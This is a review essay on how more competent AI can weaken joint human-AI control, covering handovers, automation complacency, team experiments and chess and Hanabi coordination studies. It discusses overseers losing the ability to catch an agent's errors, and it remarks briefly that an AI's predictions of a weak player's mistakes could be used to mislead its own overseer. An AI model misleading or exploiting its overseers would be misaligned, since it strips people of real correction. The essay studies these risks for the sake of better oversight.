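# When superhuman competence undermines joint human and AI control

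## How control is shared, and what it means for a better AI to make things worse

Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates a car along a highway from the on-ramp to the off-ramp. The driver must watch throughout and take the wheel when the feature disengages or an emergency arises. Some automated vehicles warn the driver with a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. A handover is any transfer of control from the AI to the human, planned or not.

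The car and its driver are an example of joint control, in which a human and an AI both affect the outcome of one task. They may act together or take turns, or one may approve what the other does. Designers use a narrower term, shared control, for systems in which a person and an AI operate the same controls in real time. Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, surveyed 55 such systems, from games to surgical robots. Their definition excludes a map application that only suggests a destination. Joint control also includes looser arrangements, such as a programmer approving code that an AI agent has written.

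People usually expect a better AI to make such an arrangement work better. Engineers and psychologists have worried for more than sixty years that it may not. The AI may act in ways its human partner cannot follow, so that the partner carries on badly from what it has done, or approves work that contains a mistake. The worry is sharpest for AI that is superhuman, meaning better than the best people at a stated task. (Being superhuman at one task implies nothing about any other.)

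The human can have three roles. A successor takes over from the AI, as the driver does at a handover, and needs to know the current situation and still have the skill to deal with it. A co-player acts alongside the AI and has to anticipate what it will do next. Drivers have this role with some lane-keeping assistants, because the driver and the system's motor can turn the steering wheel at the same time. A judge approves or evaluates the AI's work and has to be able to tell good work from bad. One person may hold several roles. The Autopilot driver, for example, is a judge while watching the car drive and becomes a successor when taking the wheel.

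An "overseer" is the person with the authority to approve, correct, stop or replace the AI's actions. Judges usually have that authority, but co-players may not. Cimolino and Graham point out that in many smart wheelchairs, the AI supervises the person and amends a command that would cause a collision.

### Testing whether a better AI makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" for cases where a human and an AI together do better than the human alone, and "synergy" for cases where they do better than either alone. Augmentation is a sensible standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Elsewhere synergy matters more, because without it the better of the two would do at least as well alone.

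Neither term establishes whether improving the AI makes things worse. To find out, an experimenter has to hold the human fixed, raise the AI's skill at working alone, and measure the team's result. The experimenter can hold the human fixed by testing the same people with each system, or by randomly assigning similar people to weaker and stronger systems.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a test of this kind. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 randomly assigned language models or with none. Experienced peers graded the work out of seven. On analytical and writing tasks that needed no outside tools, unassisted people averaged 3.52. Models working alone scored about half a point higher for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best scored above 6. People with a model averaged about 4.35, and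 their grades showed no detectable difference between models.

The weakest models scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, so teams using them achieved synergy. Teams with the strongest models did far worse than those models did alone, and Merali calls the human contribution there destructive. That is fair if the alternative is to hand in the model's draft untouched, but the teams' grades stayed the same as the models got stronger. Across all the tasks in the experiment, each year of model progress cut the time people took by about 8%.

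In the 2024 data, when the AI was the stronger party, teams did worse than the AI alone, but people also gained more over working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the second pattern again in newer studies. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of claims about human oversight, infers from the first pattern that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. This does not follow, because a team can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than people working without it.

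Experiments that do vary the AI have given different answers. Better AI helped in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title. Merali gave 300 professional translators access to models of different sizes. Ten times more model compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found the opposite. In the experiment, 181 paid recruiters each judged 44 job applications solely on the applicant's mathematical ability, which a skills survey had already measured. Some recruiters had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, others had one that was right about 75% of the time, and all knew roughly how accurate theirs was. Those with the better AI made less accurate decisions. They spent less time on each application and were quicker to follow the AI's recommendation.

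In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model how this can happen. A worker spends a fixed time *t₀* setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends time *t* reviewing and correcting the output. The AI alone succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where *s* is its scale and α measures how effectively scale raises its chance of success at the task. With review, the project succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs−t). The worker has limited hours and chooses *t* to maximize the number of successful projects. The worker knows *s* but may be wrong about α.

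With a set-up time of one hour, their formulas give the following results for 100 hours of work.

| AI's success rate alone | Worker's belief about it | Review per project | Success rate per project | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.15 hours | 68% | 32 |
| 5% | 16% | 0.89 hours | 61% | 32 |
| 18% | 50% | none | 18% | 18 |
| 18% | 18% | 0.85 hours | 65% | 35 |
| 50% | 50% | none | 50% | 50 |

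A worker who overrates both AIs equally gets 32 successes with the weak one but only 18 with the better one, because the worker stops checking the better one's work. Qi and Wang prove that if the worker's beliefs are accurate, total output never falls as the AI improves. But the success rate per project falls from 68% to 50%, since the worker sensibly takes less care over each project to finish more of them. This may be why recruiters who knew their AI's accuracy still did worse with the better one, as the experiment scored only the accuracy of each decision, not the time saved. If the projects were patients, few people would consider the last row of the table an improvement on the first, because a smaller share of patients would be treated successfully.

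In the model, the worker's chance of correcting a failed output depends only on the time spent, however advanced the AI that produced it. The model therefore leaves out work that is too difficult for the worker to understand, and the proof cannot rule out harm from such work.

In some theoretical models, the harm doesn't come from people making less effort. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers a person who accepts an AI's advice in some cases and ignores it in others. Only the AI's accuracy in the accepted cases affects the team, so a model that is more accurate overall can be a worse teammate if its extra accuracy is in cases where the person ignores it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), by contrast, a weak AI that has some of the same information as the person can mislead them, because they count the same evidence twice. This problem disappears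 when the AI is capable enough, and a still more capable AI does best working alone.

### Performance and oversight

So far, "worse" has meant a worse outcome. It can also mean that the human becomes less able to detect and correct errors. Performance and oversight often improve or decline together, but one can change without the other.

Suppose a programmer reviews 1,000 changes that a coding agent has made. The agent gets 100 of them wrong, the programmer catches 80, and 20 faults reach the product. A better agent gets only 10 wrong, but the programmer has got used to skimming and catches just one, so nine faults get through. The product has fewer than half as many faults, even though the programmer's chance of catching any given fault has dropped from 80% to 10%.

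The skimming is realistic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Whether the skimming matters depends on what the remaining faults are. Nine misaligned buttons are tolerable, but if one of the nine faults exposes every customer's password, or if the agent starts to fail in a new way, the programmer is a much weaker safeguard than the overall fault rate would suggest.

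Automation researchers know this trade-off well. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the field, describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when it works but makes trouble more likely when it fails. It also describes an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation leaves the people overseeing it less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over.

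### Four things people mean by "too competent"

Someone who calls an AI too competent for its human partner may have any of four complaints in mind. One is that the AI makes better choices than its partner has the skill to carry through. This is the only one of the four that is about greater skill itself. For example, an automated car that drives better than its owner might enter a gap in traffic that only a very good driver could use, then hand over control halfway through. The owner may understand what the car has done but lack the skill to finish it. Strong chess engines can create the same problem for a weaker teammate who has to play the next move.

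The car might also act too fast for its owner to object, even if its choices were ordinary. Cimolino and Graham describe a device that its designers slowed down for a related reason. It is a strap that stimulates the forearm so that the wearer's hand closes on a falling ruler with superhuman timing. If the hand closes before the wearer has noticed the ruler fall, the wearer does not feel in control, so the device waits a little.

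Or the car might be opaque, so that when it slows on an empty road, the owner cannot tell whether it has detected a hazard or made a mistake. Poor drivers, human or otherwise, can be just as hard to read. The last complaint is that reliability makes the owner less attentive. After months without incident, the owner looks at a phone and misses something that any attentive driver would have seen and could have handled.

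These causes tend to occur together, since a stronger system is often also faster, harder to understand and more dependable. They call for different remedies, so it matters which one an experiment has isolated. Slowing the AI down without changing its decisions would show how much harm comes from speed, and improving its displays or explanations would show how much comes from opacity. Dell'Acqua's experiment is mainly about lulling, because the applications and the task stayed the same, the recruiters worked at their own pace, and those with the better AI put in less effort. Merali's is harder to interpret, because it is unclear from the grades alone whether people stopped once the work seemed good enough or were unable to recognise, and so preserve, work better than their own.

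### Wiener and Bainbridge

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, was worried chiefly about speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. Machines work faster than humans over a limited range of tasks. Just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before stopping, people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to be useful.

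The best-known passage concerns a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because it acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before it finishes. In that case, Wiener wrote, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really desire. He compared the overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because they cannot sense where their limbs are. An off switch is likewise little help to an overseer who lacks the information to know when to press it.

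Wiener gave an example of superior skill, a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, but his argument does not depend on it. He said that machines may outpace people even where they do not exceed human intelligence, and that two controllers working on very different time scales will have trouble whichever is faster. He added that automatic programming leaves designers and operators without an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. He reasoned from examples and offered no experimental evidence.

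In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them with automation, but still leave the operator "to do the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In a chemical plant or on a flight deck, this usually means monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

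Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only been watching may have become inexperienced again. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get it. In an emergency, the operator has no time to prepare this way, and the process is likely to need unusual actions.

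Drawing on earlier studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the decisions in question, even a person whose attention never lapsed would have no adequate basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The problem arises because the computer is better and faster than the person monitoring it, and it also applies to people who judge AI work today.

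Bainbridge concluded that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods, criteria and a pace that the person can follow, even when this is not the most efficient technically. For failures that develop within seconds, too fast for such monitoring, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge held that the plant should not be built.

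## Strong moves that a weaker partner cannot follow up

An AI that is going to finish a task itself can safely create situations that only it could handle. If a less skilled person has to take over halfway through, a choice that would have been best for the AI working alone may be a bad one.

Suppose an AI can choose between two plans. Plan A succeeds 95% of the time if the AI finishes it, but only 40% of the time if a human does. Plan B succeeds 90% of the time if the AI finishes it and 70% if a human does. If *p* is the chance of a handover before the end, the overall success rates are:

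Plan A: 0.95(1 − *p*) + 0.40*p* = 0.95 − 0.55*p*

Plan B: 0.90(1 − *p*) + 0.70*p* = 0.90 − 0.20*p*

The AI should choose plan B when 0.90 − 0.20*p* is greater than 0.95 − 0.55*p*, which is true when *p* exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. In general, the plan that suits the human is better when *p* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *h*), where *g* is the other plan's advantage if the AI finishes (here 5 points) and *h* is its disadvantage if the human does (here 30 points).

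A strong AI that considers only its own chance of success will choose plan A however likely a handover is, so a better AI can produce a worse result. Suppose a weaker AI would succeed at plan A only 80% of the time and at plan B 85% of the time, so it chooses plan B. If handovers happen half the time, the weaker AI and its human partner succeed 77.5% of the time, while the stronger AI and the same partner succeed only 67.5% of the time. They would have succeeded 80% of the time if the stronger AI had chosen plan B. The stronger AI's skill lowers the success rate only because it chooses a plan as though no handover will happen.

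Planning for handovers is seldom worthwhile when they are rare. If the chance of a handover is 1 in 1,000 and the same 30 points are at stake, the AI should give up no more than 0.03 points of its own success rate, unless a failure after a handover is far worse than an ordinary one. The calculation also assumes that both plans are equally likely to end in a handover. Real automation often hands over because it is in difficulty, which may happen more often with an ambitious plan. If plan B led to a handover 5% of the time, it would succeed 89% of the time. Plan A would do worse than that if its own handover rate exceeded 11%.

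### Good positions that are hard to play

Chess is a convenient place to look for this effect. Chess programs, or engines, are far stronger than any human and can score any position. But the score measures how good the position is for someone who will then play like an engine.

In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, judged equal to within a tenth of a pawn. Online players had reached them about 16 million times in a month of sampled games. After allowing for the players' skill ratings, Park found that one side typically scored about two percentage points more than expected. When Park divided the players into two groups with no accounts in common, a position that favoured White in one group tended to favour White in the other, so the difference was not just chance. Players on the less favoured side also thought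 for longer.

People choose their openings, so some of the imbalance may come from players who know a line well. The effect is also small, but these were popular positions, and a strong engine could lead its partner into much less familiar ones.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how hard an engine's best line of play is for players to follow. In the model, a player's chance of finding the best move is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)), where Δ is the gap in quality between the best and second-best moves and Δ₀ is the smallest gap the player can readily notice. Barthelemy set Δ₀ at a whole pawn for beginners and a tenth of a pawn for experts. Difficulty, in bits, is the sum of −log₂ of these chances over the next eight moves, counting both players' moves. Barthelemy treated four bits as manageable. In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship,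 the average difficulty for beginners stayed between six and seven bits throughout the game.

Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations often have little practical value for people and should be adapted to less skilled players. But no beginners took part, and the measure of difficulty probably exaggerates the problem, because it counts a choice between two equally good moves as a full bit even though a player loses nothing by picking either one.

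How much a superhuman move helps a weak player also depends on when it is played. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) simulated cheating in games between two copies of Stockfish, both reduced to a rating of 1500, roughly that of a player past the beginner stage. Without help, White scored about 0.51 points per game, with a win counting as one and a draw as half. When full-strength Stockfish made one of White's moves at a random point, the score barely changed, and five such moves raised it only to 0.585.

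Keren then wrote a program to choose when White should make a strong move. At each turn, it estimated how the game would end if White made a weak move and if White made a strong one, assuming that both sides played weakly from then on. It also estimated whether a better opportunity was likely to come later. A single strong move timed this way raised the score to 0.705. Some of that gain must come from preventing blunders and some from leaving White with a position that a weak player can win, but the experiment does not separate the two.

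### Leela, Maia and two team games

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) put strong and weak players on the same team to measure skill-compatibility, which is how well a much weaker partner can carry on from what a strong agent has done.

Hamade and colleagues used Leela as their standard strong player. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. A search procedure uses both to look ahead, mostly along the lines that seem best so far. The researchers used a small version of Leela, but they put its rating at about 3050, which is still superhuman.

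The weak player was Maia, a similar network trained on human games (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*). Maia predicts the move that a person of a given rating would play, and it does not look ahead. Most of the team experiments used Maia 1100, which imitates players rated 1100 on the website Lichess, about the 20th percentile there.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish with limits on how far they could look ahead, and found that the weaker versions did not play more like weak humans. The strongest version best predicted human moves at almost every level, even for fairly weak players. Each of Maia's nine versions, however, was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from.

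Hamade and colleagues used two team games in which each side had one strong player and one Maia. The strong player was Leela on one side and the agent under test on the other.

In the first game, a version of tag team, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong player or its weaker partner, Maia, makes it. The partners cannot consult, and each time the strong player moves, there is a 50% chance that Maia will make the team's next move.

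The second game is hand and brain, which people also play for fun. The strong partner, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weak partner, the hand, chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that with a weaker hand, he often instinctively picks moves that suit his partner but are not the best. The researchers wanted an AI to do the same.

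### Three agents built for a weaker partner

The first agent, Tree, is Maia with a search procedure added. It looks ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations, so it considers only futures in which everyone plays like Maia. It does not use Leela. In hand and brain, it chooses a move but tells its partner only which type of piece to move.

The Expector has a model of each of the other players. In the tag-team game, it chooses the move *m* that gives the highest average chance of winning, *w*, over everyone who might make the next two moves:

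*m* = argmax E[*w* | (*m*, *s*)], where *s* is 00, 01, 10 or 11

The first digit of *s* stands for the opponents' reply and the second for the next move by the Expector's team. A 0 means the weak player makes the move, and a 1 means the strong player does. To save time, the Expector considers only five candidate moves. For each one, it predicts what would happen in the four cases, uses a quick Leela search to estimate the chance of winning after each, and averages the estimates.

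Suppose an aggressive move gives a 70% chance of winning if Leela replies and the Expector continues, but 40% if Leela replies and the Expector's partner, Maia, continues. If the opposing Maia replies, the chances are 90% if the Expector continues and 60% if its partner does. The average is 65%. A quieter move might give 66%, 62%, 72% and 68% in the same four cases, an average of 67%. The Expector would choose the quieter move, although the aggressive one is better when only the strong players move.

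In hand and brain, the Expector chooses the type of piece *p* by a similar rule, *p* = argmax E[*w* | *m*]. The average is over the moves *m* that Maia might make with that type of piece, weighted by how likely Maia is to make each one.

The third agent, Attuned, is a retrained Leela. The researchers generated 10,000 games in which teams of Leela and Maia played each other, then adjusted Leela's network to fit the moves and results. They did this separately for each team game. Attuned's evaluations reflect how positions turn out when Maia may have to play them, although it has no explicit model of its partner when it plays.

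### Better partners that were worse players

The results below show each agent's share of the points, so 50% is an even match. The opposing team in the first two rows was always Leela and Maia.

| | Tree | Expector | Attuned | Second Maia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag team, with Maia as partner | 56.5% | 66.5% | 55.0% | 7.5% |
| Hand and brain, with Maia as hand | 60.0% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 27.5% |
| Tag-team version alone against Leela | 0.5% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
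| Hand-and-brain version alone against Leela | 0.5% | – | 4.5% | 0% |

The standard error for the three agents' team scores is half a point, so none of their wins is likely to be luck. All three agents were much worse than Leela at ordinary chess, yet each was a better partner for Maia. (The hand-and-brain Expector has no solo score because it names pieces instead of choosing moves.) By the usual rating formula, the Expector alone was about 315 rating points weaker than Leela, but its tag team was about 120 points stronger than Leela's.

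To test whether Leela was too strong for Maia and any weaker partner would do better, Hamade and colleagues gave the strong player's role to a second Maia, the partner most similar to the first. That team took only 7.5% of the points in tag team. A second Maia may leave positions that suit its partner, but it also makes many mistakes. The successful agents either kept most of their strength or gained a great deal from looking ahead, and they used that strength to find moves that worked well with Maia in the game.

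Being weak is not enough to make an AI compatible with a weak partner. In hand and brain, Maia took 40% of the points against Leela and Maia when it chose its own moves without a brain, but only 27.5% with another Maia as its brain.

Leela's superhuman play made it a far better partner than a second Maia, even though it made no allowance for its weaker teammate. In tag team, Leela and Maia took 92.5% of the points against two Maias. The experiment shows that an AI can gain by giving up some strength for compatibility, but Hamade and colleagues did not vary Leela's strength, so they did not test whether a stronger Leela would be a worse partner.

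The closest test of this used a second version of Attuned, which learned only from Leela's moves, not Maia's. It was much stronger alone, scoring 36.5% against Leela, but it scored only 52% in tag team, compared with 55% for the original. This fits the idea that greater solo strength can reduce compatibility, but the difference is small, and the second version also learned from four times as many games.

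Speed and loss of attention cannot explain any of these results, since Maia never gets bored or runs out of time. The tag-team results are mostly due to skill. Opacity is probably a minor factor in that game, because the board shows everything a good player needs to choose the next move, although a weak player might find that move more easily if Leela could explain its plan.

The results for hand and brain are more mixed, because the brain can name only a type of piece. In the games against Tree, Leela named a different type from the one Maia would have moved on about 41% of turns. On roughly half of these, Maia found the move Leela would have played, which raised the chance of winning by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the move Maia would have chosen alone. On the other half, Maia played a different move with that type of piece, and the chance of winning was 2.0 points lower than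 if Maia had chosen alone. Leela could have prevented those errors by naming the exact move, but then Maia would have had nothing to decide.

### How much of the gain was cooperation

To see where the advantage came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the Expector's tag-team games, the Expector lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But the Expector's Maia lost 3.37 points per move, while the identical Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21. The Expector therefore lost 0.21 points more per move than Leela, but its partner lost 0.84 points less per move than Leela's partner.

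Some of that advantage came from helping the partner, and some from making things harder for the weak opponent, which the researchers call tricking. To estimate both effects, they compared Maia's errors after a strong player's move with its errors after a move by that player's weak teammate. For tricking, they looked at the opposing Maia's immediate reply, and for helping, at the partner's next move. They also looked for indirect effects, which show up when no strong player has moved for two turns.

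The table shows the size of each effect in percentage points per move, with Leela's figure from the same games in brackets.

| Effect | Tree | Expector | Attuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking the opposing Maia | 0.54 (−0.03) | 1.38 (−0.27) | 0.25 (−0.01) |
| Helping, after a reply by the opposing Maia | 0.36 (0.26) | 0.61 (0.30) | 0.21 (0.34) |
| Helping, after a reply by Leela | 0.46 (0.15) | 1.88 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.20) |
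| Indirect advantage over Leela's team | 0.56 | −0.18 | 0.37 |

The Expector helped its partner and tricked the other side a lot, but it gave its partner no advantage beyond that, which makes sense for a program that considers only the next two moves. Attuned didn't help its partner measurably more than Leela did. It won by tricking the other side and by gradually steering the game towards positions in which its own Maia made fewer errors than Leela's. Tree did some of all three, and further analysis suggested that for both Tree and Attuned the longer-range effects mattered more than the immediate tricks.

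Hamade and colleagues also built two simplified Expectors. One looked only at the opponents' next move, so it could trick them but not help its partner. It took 62.5% of the points. The other assumed that Leela would make every opposing move, so it had no reason to set traps for Maia and could gain only by helping its partner. It took 57.0%.

For most joint control, 57.0% is the more relevant result. A driver taking over a car has no weak opponent for the car to trick, and neither does a programmer who takes over an agent's work. By this measure, helping alone produced an advantage of 7 points over an even score, less than half of the full Expector's 16.5. It may understate what helping can achieve, because the helping version was wrong half the time about who would reply. Still, much of what looks like good teamwork in the headline result was skill at exploiting a weak player's mistakes.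 (An AI could use the same kind of prediction to mislead its own overseer.)

Tree's success in hand and brain raises the same doubt. When Tree got its hand to make a move the hand would not have chosen, the opponents lost an average of 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela did so. Tree's corrections also improved its own hand's moves less than Leela's did, so at least part of Tree's advantage came from causing trouble for the other team.

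### Unfamiliar partners

The Expector had an unusual advantage in the main experiment, because its model of Maia was Maia itself. No AI will have such an accurate model of a human partner. Hamade and colleagues therefore tested what happened when the model was wrong. The Expector's results in tag team were as follows.

| Weak player in the Expector's model | Actual weak player | Expector team's score |
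|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | Maia 1100 | 66.5% |
| Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 | 53.0% |
| Maia 1900 | Maia 1900 | 65.5% |
| Maia 1900 | Maia 1100 | 55.0% |
| Maia of the nearest rating | Models of 23 individuals | 53.3% (median) |
| Maia 1100 | Weakened Stockfish | 44.0% |
| Weakened Stockfish | Weakened Stockfish | 55.0% |
| Weakened Stockfish | Maia 1100 | 43.5% |

Each of the 23 individual models imitated one real Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900. The Expector used only a general model of players at about that level. It beat Leela's team in 18 cases, and the other five were too close to call after 3,000 games each. So a rough idea of the partner's ability usually helped a little, but the typical advantage fell from 16.5 points to 3.3. Modeling the individual player made a large difference, raising the Expector's score from 57% to 68% for one player rated 1650.

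Overestimating the weak player was also safer than underestimating them. Across both team games, all three agents built for Maia 1900 beat Leela's team when they played with Maia 1100. The agents built for Maia 1100 lost in three of six tests with Maia 1900, and in the worst case Attuned scored only 37.5% in hand and brain. Hamade and colleagues suspect that the agents built for the weaker player took risks to set traps, and that Maia 1900 did not fall for them. If that is right, overestimating may not be safer where there is no opponent. An AI whose only task is to help its partner could do more harm by overestimating them and leaving them with something too difficult.

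The clearest failure came when the Expector built for Maia was paired with a weakened Stockfish, which played at the same standard as Maia 1100 but in a very different style. The Expector took only 44% of the points, while Leela, which had no model of its partner, did better. An AI needs to predict which mistakes its partner tends to make as well as how many, and a confident but wrong prediction can be worse than none. Engineers therefore cannot make an AI compatible with people just by training it alongside a weakened copy of itself, because weakened engines do not make human mistakes.

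Models of human play have improved since these experiments. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) describes Maia-3, which uses the network design from *Chessformer* (2026), as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. In Carlson's tests, it still matched the exact moves of players rated above 2500 only about 62% of the time. An Expector does not need to be right every time, because it can average over likely moves. However, most tasks outside chess have no comparable record of what people do.

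### Tests with people

The main limitation of Hamade and colleagues' work is that every weak player was a program. They call experiments with human players a natural next step.

People might do better than Maia with a partner like Leela. Maia plays each position as if it came from an ordinary game. A person who knew that a much stronger partner might make the next move could keep the position simple and leave the difficult decisions to the partner. A person could also learn the partner's habits over many games. But people get tired and lose confidence when they cannot see the point of a move. Maia is also likely to be a less reliable stand-in for people in positions that human players seldom reach, the kind a superhuman partner might create.

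In 2017, two leading Go professionals, Gu Li and Lian Xiao, played a tag-team game against each other, each alternating moves with a copy of AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman Go program. According to Google (2017), Lian's side won, and both players admired AlphaGo's moves. But they played only one game, and both had the same AI, so we cannot tell whether a more accommodating partner would have served either of them better. Freestyle chess, in which people consult engines before deciding on a move, does not answer this question either, because nobody has to continue from a move they did not choose.

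Researchers have done little work on human and AI teams in chess since then. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 chess studies published since 2023 and found only seven that evaluated how well people and AI complement each other. Nobody appears to have repeated the tag-team experiment with human players.

The nearest study is *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025). In it, 21 members of a chess club, rated from 400 to 2200, played hand and brain with an AI and chose before every move whether to be the hand or the brain. The AI was always Maia at a rating of 1500, so some participants were better than their partner and none had a superhuman one. The study had no second AI for comparison, so it cannot measure skill-compatibility.

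The study does offer some evidence that changing roles leads to worse moves. Participants switched on 405 of 1,167 moves. Excluding positions that one side had clearly won, the team's move was on average 0.79 pawns worse than the best available when the participant had just switched, and 0.60 pawns worse when they had not. After allowing for differences between participants, Nargund and colleagues estimate that errors were about 29% larger on turns with a switch. However, participants decided when to switch, and may have done so when they were already in trouble. Positions just before a switch did not differ significantly from others on a measure of how critical they were, but that measure may have missed what made a position difficult for a particular person.

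In interviews, participants described trying to predict their partner much as the Expector does. One chose to be the brain to limit how many ways the AI could go wrong. Another called this role "double thinking" because it meant choosing a piece and working out what the AI would do with it. This participant gave it up when time was short.

As hands, the participants had the opposite problem. They could see which piece the AI had chosen, but not why. One wondered, "why does it want me to move that piece?" and thought there might be a deeper reason. Two suspected the AI of playing badly on purpose. Their partner imitated an ordinary club player, so superhuman skill did not cause their confusion.

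## Skilled play that depends on conventions the human does not know

In some joint tasks, an action is also a message. For example, two card players may agree beforehand that discarding a low heart means "lead spades". Such a convention is an arbitrary way of acting or signalling that works only if both partners know it. An AI that has practised only with copies of itself can pick up conventions that no human has seen, and may depend on them to play well.

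Researchers call this kind of practice self-play. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show how self-play produces private codes. One player, Alice, sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, can guess which it is or decline to guess. A right guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong guess loses them 10, and declining earns them 0.5. Alice can turn on a light bulb or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can instead give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game, which earns the pair 1 point.

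When two agents learn this game together, they learn to signal the answer with the bulb, which they can do without losing points. The rules give no reason for "on" to mean dog rather than cat, so chance decides which meaning they adopt first, and further training strengthens it. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs separately, and each pair learned to score 10 points every time. When the researchers matched the Alice from each pair with the Bobs from the others, about half of these new teams scored 10 and the rest lost 10.

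Signalling to a newcomer therefore earns 0 points on average, which is worse than ending the game at once. Removing the barrier earns 5 points as long as Bob can tell a cat from a dog. If *q* is the chance that Bob knows Alice's code, signalling earns 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 points on average, so it beats removing the barrier only when *q* is above 75%.

### When a more skilful partner would not help

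Bob needs only one sentence from Alice explaining the code. Being cleverer would not help him, because nothing in the rules would let him work the code out. A weak player who inherits a hard chess position, by contrast, may lose even after hearing the plan.

One way to tell the two faults apart is to pair an AI with another that is just as strong but trained separately. If the team's performance collapses, the partner's lack of skill cannot be the reason.

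Researchers have done this many times with Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards and sees only the other player's cards. Together they try to build five piles, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a scarce token to give a hint. A hint identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one number.

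Because hints are scarce, good players give them extra meaning. If two players reveal a colour only when the card is safe to play, "green" also means "play this". Human players use conventions too, but self-play can produce much stranger ones. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card.

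In the card game Hanabi, SAD, an agent trained by self-play, averaged 23.97 points with a copy of itself but only 2.52 with SAD agents from other training runs. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already reported that teams of separately trained learning agents scored only slightly above zero. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance* calls the scores of self-play agents with their usual partners superhuman, so both players on the failed teams were superhuman. They failed because each player's moves had private meanings that the other did not know. Greater skill matters only indirectly, because an AI under pressure to score higher has more reason to give its moves such meanings.

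### Self-play in a shared kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play, which had worked so well in chess and Go, might not produce good teammates. In a competitive game, an opponent who plays worse than the AI expects makes the AI's task easier. In one of the paper's examples, the AI expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the AI aims for 8 points that depend on its partner's best reply, but the partner chooses differently and they get 1.

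Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. They recruited 60 people online, and each played in five kitchen layouts with one of three agents. One agent had learned by playing with copies of itself, and another by playing with a changing population of AI agents. The third had learned to cooperate with a crude imitation of a human player, built from about eight recorded games per layout.

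The agent trained with the human model scored significantly better overall than either of the other agents. It scored higher than both in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In some layouts, a person playing with this agent outscored two people playing together.

The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually played as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people who went the other way until the people gave in. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and would stand waiting for its soup while the person filled the other.

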